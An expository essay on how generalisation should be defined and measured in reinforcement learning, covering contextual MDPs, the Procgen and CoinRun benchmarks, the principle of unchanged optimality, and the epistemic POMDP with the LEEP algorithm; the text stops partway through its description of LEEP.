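# What Generalisation Should Mean in Reinforcement Learning

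## Agents, tasks and the meanings of generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent generalises when it does well on something outside its training. Researchers disagree about whether that something should be another level of the same game, another goal in the same building, a longer task, or an unfamiliar environment. The usual definition comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Under this definition, an agent generalises if it does well on new tasks drawn from the same source as its training tasks.

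### One task: the Markov decision process

A robot carries parcels between the rooms of an office building. At each time step it is in a state, which covers its position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel. It chooses an action, such as moving one step north or putting the parcel down, then enters a new state and receives a number called the reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this loop as the standard form of the reinforcement learning problem.

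A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), and a distribution p(s₀) over starting states. The transition function gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's wheels slip more as they heat up, for example, the state has to include their temperature.

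A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return, the total reward over an episode (one complete run, such as a single delivery). Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing before, with γ = 0.9 and no obstacles. Under the best policy, a starting point ten steps from the destination has a value of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. At forty steps the value is 0.9³⁹, about 0.016, so the reward for a distant delivery adds little value at the start of the trip.

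A task's horizon is the number of steps it needs, though researchers also use the word for a cap on episode length. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach point out in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that long horizons are also hard because the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about a million action sequences of length ten, and about 10²⁴ of length forty.

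An MDP with a single reward function describes a single job, so a robot that serves a whole building needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which takes both the current state s and a goal g as input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) credits the idea to Kaelbling's 1993 work and notes that goals are usually states but can also be ordinary sentences. Instead of writing a reward function for every job, the designer can reward the agent whenever its state matches the goal. The value function becomes V(s, g), the expected return from state s when the goal is g. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim as a policy that efficiently reaches any goal from any starting state. In a building with 200 rooms, that includes 39,800 combinations of a starting room and a different goal room.

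### The guarantee in supervised learning

Suppose the robot also needs a classifier that reads room numbers from photographs of doors. Engineers collect labelled photographs, train the classifier on most of them and hold out the rest as a test set. They assume that all the photographs are independent draws from one distribution. In-distribution generalisation is good performance on new draws from that distribution.

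Test error is a good estimate of the true error rate because the classifier no longer changes once training is over. Each test photograph is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on n test photographs lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true error rate. For 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives its hold-out bound this way.

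Low error on the training set is weaker evidence, because the learning procedure chose the classifier by looking at those very photographs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty in the theory: a classifier that had merely memorised its training photographs would make no mistakes on them and might still be useless. One way round the difficulty is a theorem that Wilson (2025) presents in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Before seeing any data, give each candidate classifier h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate separately, and allow each a failure probability of δP(h). The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so the resulting bound holds for all the candidates at once, including whichever one training selects:

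true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

The usual choice is to give simple classifiers more weight. A classifier that compresses to 1,000 bits might have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With 100,000 training photographs and δ = 0.05, the last term is then about 0.06, so low training error predicts low test error. With 1,000 photographs it is about 0.59, and the bound is nearly useless. The bound is also weak for the memorising classifier, because its description has to contain the photographs' labels. Wilson argues that the same reasoning covers large neural networks, which often compress well despite having many parameters, and reports informative bounds for models with billions of parameters.

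Both calculations depend on the training and test photographs coming from the same distribution. If all the training photographs were taken during the day and the robot works at night, neither calculation applies to its error rate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, acknowledges that this assumption is strong, but notes that predictions about a different distribution also require strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

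### What changes when the learner acts

The robot's training data depend on its policy, which changes during training, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. A robot that always turns left, for example, never collects any data about the right-hand corridor. Each state the robot encounters also depends on the one before.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue that a held-out set is a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because setting aside part of the recorded experience would test how well the agent uses data it already has and ignore whether it explored enough of the environment. They instead divide states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach only by acting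 differently. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from the training starts. They count success on on-policy states as the weakest form of generalisation, and observe that much research implicitly relies on it.

Their example is Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns reward for each line segment it crosses for the first time. They took an agent that had learned the game and started it on a board with one segment already filled in. This put the agent, if anything, closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. The result shows that an agent can score highly from the usual start and still fail from a slightly different one, though one altered board cannot show how common such failures are.

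Goals raise a separate difficulty. The door classifier has a fixed list of answers, but the robot takes requests from whoever works in the building, and nobody listed those requests before training. To test the robot on held-out requests, someone must first choose a distribution to draw them from.

### Many tasks: the contextual MDP

To compare training tasks with test tasks, we need a way to describe a whole family of tasks. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) considers a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device, and calls such variables the context. The context c stays constant throughout an episode, and a function maps each context to its own MDP. All the MDPs have the same states and actions.

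*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on this definition but makes the context part of the state. The full state is a pair (s, c), and the transition function never changes c within an episode. The context can determine the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent observes. For the robot, c might specify the floor plan, how slippery the floor is and the destination. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, c is the seed number used to generate the level. Goal-conditioned policies fit the same scheme if the context includes a goal that the agent can observe.

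What a test measures depends partly on whether the agent can observe the context. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that a benchmark should admit a single policy that is optimal on every training and test task. Changes in gravity break this principle when they alter the best action and the agent cannot detect them. The principle also fails for a delivery robot that is not told its destination, because no single policy can take the shortest route both to room 12 and to room 80. Even if the robot had learned well, it would score low because it lacked this information.

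Write M_train for the family restricted to the training contexts, M_test for the family restricted to the test contexts, and R(π, M) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in M. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

GenGap(π) = R(π, M_train) − R(π, M_test)

In supervised learning the subtraction is reversed, because a lower loss is better. Their survey concerns zero-shot tests, in which the agent gets no further training on the test tasks. It distinguishes three settings.

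- **Training and test are identical.** The robot learns in one building and its engineers test it in that building. This is the classical practice in reinforcement learning, for instance on Atari games, and the gap is zero by construction.
- **Training and test contexts come from the same distribution.** Engineers draw fifty floor plans at random from a large catalogue, train the robot on those, and test it on the catalogue as a whole. This is in-distribution generalisation, carried over from supervised learning.
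- **Training and test contexts come from different distributions.** The robot learns in simulation and then works in a real building. This is out-of-distribution generalisation.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training on a limited number of contexts typically produces an overfitted policy, even when those contexts come from the test distribution. The supervised bound suggests why, since its n counts independent draws. If each independent draw is a floor plan, a million steps in five buildings still give n = 5.

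Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" differently. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a study of car racing, tests on a held-out subset of contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) requires the training and test distributions to have different supports, meaning that the sets of contexts they can produce differ. By that standard, a robot tested on the same floor plans it trained on, but at different frequencies, is not out of distribution.

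The gap is also easy to misread. Suppose robot A delivers 95% of its parcels in the training buildings and 80% in new ones, while robot B delivers 10% in both. A has a gap of 15 points and B has none, but A is the better robot, even in new buildings. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when rewards are not comparable between training and test. They recommend judging agents chiefly by test performance and using the gap as a supplementary measure, either to break ties or when a user would accept a somewhat lower score in exchange for fewer surprises after deployment.

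### The unit of generalisation

None of these formulas specifies the unit of generalisation, which is what to compare between training and test. Candidates include states, levels, goals, start-goal pairs, task lengths and whole environments. The same test can count as a test of generalisation or not, depending on which unit the researcher picks.

Suppose the robot's building has two wings of 100 rooms each, joined by a lobby. For each training trip, engineers pick a wing at random and then pick a start and a goal at random within it. For each test trip, they pick a start in one wing and a goal in the other. In both training and the test, every room has probability 1/200 of being the start and 1/200 of being the goal. But every start-goal pair in the test had probability zero in training.

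| Unit | Training | Test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Any of 200 rooms, equally likely | The same | In-distribution |
| Goal | Any of 200 rooms, equally likely | The same | In-distribution |
| Start-goal pair | Both rooms in one wing | Rooms in different wings | Out-of-distribution |
| Task length | Trips within a wing | Many trips longer than any in training | Out-of-distribution |
| Environment | One building | The same building | Identical |

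If some training trips pass through the lobby, the robot may even have visited every state on the way. Pair and length are also separate units, because a trip can join a new pair of rooms at a familiar distance, such as two rooms ten steps apart on either side of the lobby. In a fixed building, however, a trip longer than any in training always joins a new pair.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studies whether agents succeed on new pairs of familiar states and goals, which researchers call stitching. Myers and colleagues study whether agents trained on nearby goals succeed on distant ones, which they call horizon generalisation. New combinations of familiar values can also arise with physical quantities. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with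 gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent has therefore met each value in a test with both at 0.5, but never the two together.

A researcher can write any of these units into a contextual MDP by making it part of the context. The test across the two wings counts as out-of-distribution if the context is the start-goal pair, but training and test are identical if the context is only the building. Irpan and Song make a related point about chance, concluding that what counts as memorisation depends on the point of view. A robot that starts each day in a random room can be described as facing one MDP with a random start or 200 MDPs with fixed starts. If it fails from an unfamiliar room, it has not fully mastered its one task under the first description, and has failed to generalise to a new task under the second. Kirk and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by adopting a convention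 that does not automatically treat the random seed of a stochastic environment as a context. They also note that generalisation in reinforcement learning used to mean coping with new states inside a single MDP.

A definition of generalisation for agents meant to do many tasks must therefore specify both the unit and how far the test may differ from training. The in-distribution definition is supported by a theorem and uses a quantity that researchers can estimate by sampling, but it takes the distribution of tasks as given. A definition that covers new pairs, longer trips or unfamiliar buildings may be closer to what people will want from the robot. However, it needs a sound assumption about how the new tasks resemble the old ones, or it may set a standard that no learner could meet. Which definition should researchers use for such agents, and for which purposes is the in-distribution default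 good enough?

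## New levels of the same game

The in-distribution test is a fairly recent default in reinforcement learning. Until about 2018, researchers usually tested an agent on the same levels it had trained on. Their main benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games in which an agent keeps meeting nearly identical states. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues called this practice customary and warned that it gives little insight into generalisation. They also suggested that few researchers used the standard remedies for overfitting because these bring no visible benefit when agents are tested on their training levels.

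An experiment in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) shows how much memorisation the older practice could hide. To imitate Atari, the researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each of 16 games. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. The researchers then put the levels in random order. Scores fell so far that the researchers concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

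### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built to separate training from testing. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a seed number, which gives researchers about four billion levels to divide between training and testing.

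The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, then tested it zero-shot on new levels from the same generator. They compared Nature-CNN, a small image-processing network with three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN, which has 15. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

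| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. More levels closed the gap even though the amount of training stayed the same, so the first agents' training levels had lacked variety. The variety an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 mazes.

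The table also contains a real example of a misleading gap. IMPALA-CNN trained on 2,000 levels solves more new levels than Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 (90.9% against 87.6%), even though its gap is larger (6.9 points against 1.7).

### Procgen

Procgen extended this method to 16 games, including a harder version of CoinRun. For the default hard mode, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and use 200 million steps. For researchers with less computing power, they offer an easy mode with 200 levels and 25 million steps, which shortens a training run from about 24 GPU-hours to 3. The easy mode became the usual choice. Both modes test agents on the full distribution of levels.

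They also trained agents in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games the training score also rose once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help the agent with others.

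Because the games use different scoring scales, Procgen papers often report a normalised return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is the best possible score or an estimate of it.

The protocol spread quickly. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers of a 2020 competition built on Procgen complained that Atari does not require agents to generalise in any meaningful way. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on the full easy distribution, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) calls its similar set-up standard. But the older practice persists in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*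 (2026), which reports Procgen scores on the 200 levels its agents trained on. Such scores can show how well an algorithm learns but not whether it generalises.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent progress on Procgen has come from changes to the network that processes the image. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave agents several recent frames at once and widened the network. This cut the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1) from 0.58 to 0.36, which matched or beat the best methods of the time. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, changed one step of IMPALA-CNN so that each final feature map is averaged into one number. The modified network outperformed larger and more complex models. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026)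 reports gains from sharper images.

Some trained agents score no better on new levels than an agent that plays at random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to unlock a path through a maze to a gem, and earns 10 points for reaching it. After 25 million steps, the trained agents averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents had learned something about the training levels, but it didn't measurably help them on new ones.

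The score also depends on how the tester turns the policy's probabilities into actions. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari found that agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled their actions. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. Nine of eleven published codebases that test on new Procgen levels never specify which method to use. The Miner agents had only 8 million steps of training, so these figures do not represent the best current methods. They still show that a gap is hard to interpret without a score for random play.

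### What a seed hides

The protocol gives a good estimate of how an agent will perform, on average, on another level from the same generator. The hold-out argument from supervised learning applies to independently drawn levels just as it does to photographs, whatever the levels look like. Kirk and colleagues argue that testing on held-out seeds should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, and that testing on the training environment should be treated as a special case.

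They are more critical of seeds as a tool for research. In Procgen's Maze game, a single seed determines the maze's size, layout and background. Two levels with different seeds can therefore differ in all three, and when an agent solves one and fails the other, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. A researcher who controls only the seed can vary the number of training levels, but cannot train the agent on small mazes and test it on large ones without labelling the generated levels or rewriting the generator.

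A high average score can hide problems too. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so the standard test cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right. Later researchers moved the coin to tell the two apart.

Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with direct control. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify parts of a level and let the generator fill in the rest. Their criticism means that a Procgen average, even if correct, gives little help in explaining a failure or predicting what will happen when one particular feature changes.

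### One policy for every task

The benchmark itself may also cause a low test score. Irpan and Song therefore propose the principle of unchanged optimality, under which one policy should be optimal on every training and test task. Supervised learning normally satisfies the equivalent condition automatically. A photograph of a dog has the same correct label in the training set and the test set, so a single classifier can in principle get every example right. Changing the background textures in CoinRun also satisfies the principle, because the best action stays the same.

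Irpan and Song's example of a violation is a hidden change in gravity in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. In many MuJoCo tasks, the agent observes only the current positions and velocities of a robot's joints, which do not reveal how strong gravity is.

A robot jumping onto a ledge needs a hard push under strong gravity and a gentle one under weak gravity. If each kind of gravity occurs in half the episodes, and the wrong push always fails, a robot that sees only its current position and velocity cannot succeed more than half the time. A test score of 50% would then reflect missing information rather than a failure to generalise.

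The designer can restore the principle by adding the strength of gravity to the agent's input, or by giving the agent a record of its recent states and actions, from which it can work out the gravity. The second remedy is imperfect if the first action matters, because the agent has to take it before any record exists.

Unchanged optimality makes success possible but does not guarantee it. Irpan and Song acknowledge that even when the principle holds, a policy can be optimal on the training tasks without being optimal on the rest. In CoinRun, for example, agents with 100 training levels still failed on a third of new ones, even though its designers report that their algorithms learn a nearly optimal policy for all levels when they have enough training levels and time.

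### States the agent would not reach

Instead of testing an agent on new levels, Witty and colleagues propose putting it in states that its own policy would not reach. In Amidar, the game in which one filled-in line segment cut an agent's reward by an order of magnitude, they defined success by two conditions. The agent's estimate of its future reward must be close to the reward it then collects, and that reward must be close to the best possible. An agent has high "repetition" performance if it meets both conditions in every on-policy state, high "interpolation" performance if it meets them in every off-policy state, and high "extrapolation" performance if it meets them in every unreachable state.

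They include unreachable states because an agent could pass the other tests by brute force. With enough exploration, an agent that stores a separate value for every state and action in a table could visit every reachable state and learn the right action in each, without being able to handle a state it had never seen.

Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar so they could change one feature at a time. Their agents used deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each available action. The agents did worst when the researchers filled in up to four line segments or moved the player's starting position. In these games, the agents mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a segment. Agents trained directly on the altered games reached 77% and 90% of the baseline score, so the games themselves were not much harder. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled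 the reward on the altered boards.

These experiments changed only one feature at a time, so they could show what the agent failed to handle, which a test on a new Procgen seed cannot do. But they covered one game, and the agents had trained from a single starting position, so the results are weak evidence about agents trained on thousands of levels. The definition is also hard to apply. It requires good performance in every state of a set, which no finite sample of states can confirm. And whether a state counts as unreachable depends on where training begins. If episodes started at random positions, the test with a moved player would no longer use an unreachable state.

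### The case for the default

The best argument for the in-distribution default is that we cannot guarantee success on new tasks without assuming something about how they relate to the old ones. Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove a guarantee from the contextual MDP definition alone, because that definition allows the test contexts to have nothing in common with the training contexts. They compare this to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Improving performance on some tasks could therefore worsen it on others.

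For example, a delivery robot in an unfamiliar building must pass ten junctions, each with a left and a right corridor, and it cannot turn back. Only one sequence of turns leads to the right room, and neither the robot's training nor anything it sees in the building indicates which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible buildings. Any fixed sequence of turns works in exactly one of them, so every training method has the same average success rate, 1 in 1,024. A robot trained to prefer left turns would do better in some buildings and worse in others.

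The in-distribution default is to draw the training and test levels from the same generator. Doing so replaces this missing knowledge with an assumption the tester can enforce, so the tester needs no theory of what makes two levels similar. Testing on levels from a different distribution without such a theory risks penalising an agent for failing to guess how those levels would differ.

However, the argument shows only that some assumption is necessary, not that it has to be a shared distribution. Real buildings have signs and numbered doors, and a robot that learned to read them in one building could use them in another. The assumption of a shared distribution may also fail once the robot leaves the laboratory. A very broad training distribution makes that less likely, but someone still has to decide what to include.

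### Similar tasks can still be hard

Tasks from the same distribution can also take a great deal of interaction to learn, even when they closely resemble one another. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study how many queries an agent needs to find a policy that does well on average over a distribution of tasks, which is the in-distribution goal. A query means trying one action in one state.

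Let H be the horizon, and let the total reward in an episode lie between 0 and 1. If two tasks have the same transitions and their rewards differ by at most ξ at each step, then any policy's expected return differs between them by at most ξH. When ξ is much smaller than 1/H, a policy that is good for one task is also good for the other, so generalisation is easy.

The trouble starts when ξ is about 1/H, because the small differences can then add up to a large one over an episode. Malik and colleagues prove that some families of this kind require a number of queries on the order of

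min(A^H, 2^d)

where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe each state and action. With four actions, a horizon of 20 and at least 40 features, that is about a trillion, up to a constant factor. This is the cost of finding, with probability at least one half, a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's (a linear policy ranks actions by a weighted sum of their features).

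The bound holds under conditions that seem to favour the agent. It can sample unlimited tasks and try any action in any state. It has an efficient method for solving each task separately, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Finding that shared policy is still hard. Suppose a robot can make its delivery to any of several desks in each task, but only one desk is acceptable in every task. The robot can easily find a desk that works for one task, but this does not reveal which desk works for all of them.

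Malik and colleagues also show that the problem is tractable when the tasks share deterministic transitions and one policy is nearly optimal in every task from every state, not just from the start. Their algorithm builds a plan one step at a time. At each step it tries every action in many sampled tasks, adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return from then on, and keeps the action with the highest average. This works because the same policy can achieve nearly the best return in all the tasks. Otherwise, each task's best return might need a different policy, and the average would be higher than any single policy could achieve. The number of queries is polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions and the number of features. The rewards can differ between tasks by any amount, as long as one policy remains nearly optimal in all of them from every state.

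The lower bound gives no reason to prefer in-distribution tests over others, since it applies to in-distribution performance itself. It is about how hard it is to find a good policy, while the hold-out argument is about how accurately we can measure one. It is also a worst-case result, for policies that cannot identify their task. CoinRun is evidently far from the worst case, since an agent can see much of the level around it, and the IMPALA-CNN agents solved 97.8% of new levels after training on 16,000.

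## Repeated guesses on unseen tasks

In supervised learning, engineers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible on the training set, and count on enough data and a suitable model to keep the test error close to the training error. Reinforcement learning researchers have largely adopted this approach, training an agent to earn as much reward as possible on its training tasks and then running the same policy on new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, prove that this policy can perform poorly on new tasks, even when those tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

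### The robotic zookeeper

The opening example is a robot that feeds otters. In each zoo, it must find the otter enclosure in one of two ways. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otters, which works whenever the robot interprets the drawing correctly.

The robot trains in a limited number of zoos and learns to read all of their maps perfectly. The map is then more reliable than the windows in every training zoo, so an algorithm that maximises training reward learns to use the map. But each new zoo has a map the robot has never seen. If it misreads one new map in five, it finds the otters in 80% of new zoos, while a robot that looked through the windows would find them in 95%. Looking through the windows is therefore better in new zoos, even though it is not optimal in any training zoo.

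Unlike a robot that cannot detect a change in gravity, this robot can observe everything it needs, because the map shows exactly where the otters are. The example also satisfies Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, since following the map correctly is the best policy in every zoo. The problem is that the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read all of them. With enough training zoos, it could learn to read new maps correctly more than 95% of the time, and using the map would become the right choice.

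### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues also built a task that is almost ordinary image classification. It uses FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees the same picture throughout an episode and guesses its label. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again, up to 20 guesses in total.

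The experiment trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. Deep Q-networks learn deterministic, memoryless policies, which always take the same action in the same state, regardless of what happened earlier. Every fully observed MDP has an optimal policy of this kind. Since the picture does not change after a wrong guess, the agent repeats that guess until the episode ends.

The researchers compared this agent with two others. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the deep Q-network did worst on new ones. Before training, the researchers had filled its store of past experience with every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration cannot explain the result.

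Suppose an agent's first choice of label is right for 80% of new pictures, and its second choice is right for the rest. If the agent keeps repeating its first guess, it scores 0 in 80% of episodes and −20 in the others, an average of −4. If it eliminates wrong labels as it goes, it loses only one point in 20% of episodes, an average of −0.2.

| Strategy on new pictures (invented example) | Needs memory? | Average return |
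|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | No | −4 |
| Most likely label once, then any of the ten labels at random | Yes | −1.76 |
| Choose at random between the two likely labels, in the ratio 2 to 1 | No | −0.8 |
| Most likely label, then the next most likely | Yes | −0.2 |

If each episode allowed only one guess, repetition and elimination would both average −0.2, so the difference between them comes entirely from the extra guesses. Training does not favour elimination, because an agent that knows every training label never needs a second guess.

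The 2-to-1 ratio comes from a formula that Ghosh and colleagues derive for the best memoryless policy. If the correct label is y and the agent picks it with probability π(y) on every attempt, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average, ignoring the time limit. Weighting this by p(y), the probability that y is correct, and minimising the total gives

π(y) ∝ √p(y)

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1.

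Ghosh's blog post about the work, *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021), describes the same failure in mazes that the agent sees from above. An agent that mistakenly walks into a wall sees an unchanged picture, so it walks into the wall again. Some randomness breaks the loop. This may partly explain why Keshari's Miner agents scored far better on new levels when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one.

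### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training turns a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. They call this the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. They construct it in four steps.

1. Choose a prior P(M), which gives the probability of each possible environment M before training. In the guessing game, each M is a complete rule for labelling pictures. In Procgen, it would be a whole family of levels and not a single level.
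2. Use the training data D to calculate the posterior, P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) P(M). This removes every rule that mislabels a training picture, but leaves many rules that agree on the training pictures and disagree about others.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Let the agent observe the state s within that environment, but not which environment it is in.

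The full state of the new problem is the pair (M, s), and M stays fixed during an episode:

T((M, s′) | (M, s), a) = T_M(s′ | s, a)

r((M, s), a) = r_M(s, a)

If the agent knew M, it would need nothing else, but M is hidden, so its past experience within the episode is useful evidence. Suppose rules with 80% of the posterior probability label a picture "coat" and the rest label it "shirt". If "coat" turns out to be wrong, those rules are impossible, and the agent should guess "shirt". An agent without memory cannot make this inference, so its best policy is to choose between the labels at random.

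An agent could safely ignore its uncertainty if a single policy were optimal in every environment that fits the training data. This condition is stronger than unchanged optimality, which concerns only the tasks that actually exist. In the guessing game, giving the true label is optimal for every picture, but the remaining rules imply different true labels.

Proposition 5.1 in the paper connects this construction to test performance. If the true environment M is a draw from the prior, and the training data D come from it, then every policy π satisfies

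J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The left side is the policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time, given the training data. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return.

The proof takes one line, because both sides average the same returns over the same posterior. The proposition depends on the prior being correct. An agent whose prior wrongly made "shirt" the least likely label could try all nine other labels first. The no-free-lunch argument showed that some assumption about new tasks is unavoidable, and here the prior supplies it. The proposition does not show how to find a good prior.

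### Nearly certain and still wrong

A policy can also be a bad choice even if it is very probably optimal. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a pair of simple environments. As a numerical version of their construction, suppose that each press of a button earns 1 point in 99% of environments and loses 199 points in the other 1%. Always pressing is optimal with probability 99%, yet it averages −1 point per step. Pressing half the time averages −0.5, and never pressing averages 0.

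Another construction has two buttons and two equally likely environments. Each button earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, so pressing either averages −0.5 points. The best memoryless policy is to press neither, although each environment has a button worth pressing. The optimal policy for each environment always presses a button, so no combination of these policies can produce the choice to press neither.

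Adding randomness everywhere does not solve the problem. Suppose the delivery robot is back in a building with ten junctions, but the correct route is now equally likely to be all left turns or all right turns. A wrong route brings the robot back to the entrance. The best memoryless policy turns at random at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way. It succeeds on half its attempts, while a robot that turns at random at every junction succeeds on one in 1,024. Many algorithms give an agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, but Ghosh and colleagues show that such a bonus can fail in this way if it doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

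### The recipe and the target

Ghosh and colleagues accept in-distribution performance as the target. They judge a policy by its expected return over the whole contextual MDP, and Proposition 5.1 identifies the policy that maximises this return. They object to finding the best policy for the training tasks and expecting it to be the best for new ones.

An in-distribution test would expose the zookeeper's mistake. Engineers who held out some zoos would see that the map reader succeeds in 80% of them and the window-watcher in 95%. They could then choose the better robot, but only if they had trained one that looks through windows, and an algorithm that maximises reward in the training zoos would not produce one.

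The recipe also improves as the number of training tasks grows, because fewer environments remain consistent with the data. In CoinRun, agents trained on 16,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels. The result matters most when training tasks are scarce, as in Procgen's easy mode, which has 200 training levels.

### LEEP

Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for a game that the agent sees as images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP draws several random samples from the training levels, with replacement, and trains a separate policy on each. The samples overlap but differ, so disagreement between the policies is a rough sign that the training levels have not settled which action is best. LEEP then combines the policies π₁, …, πₙ by taking the highest probability that any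 of them gives to each action, and rescaling:

π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ_a′ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

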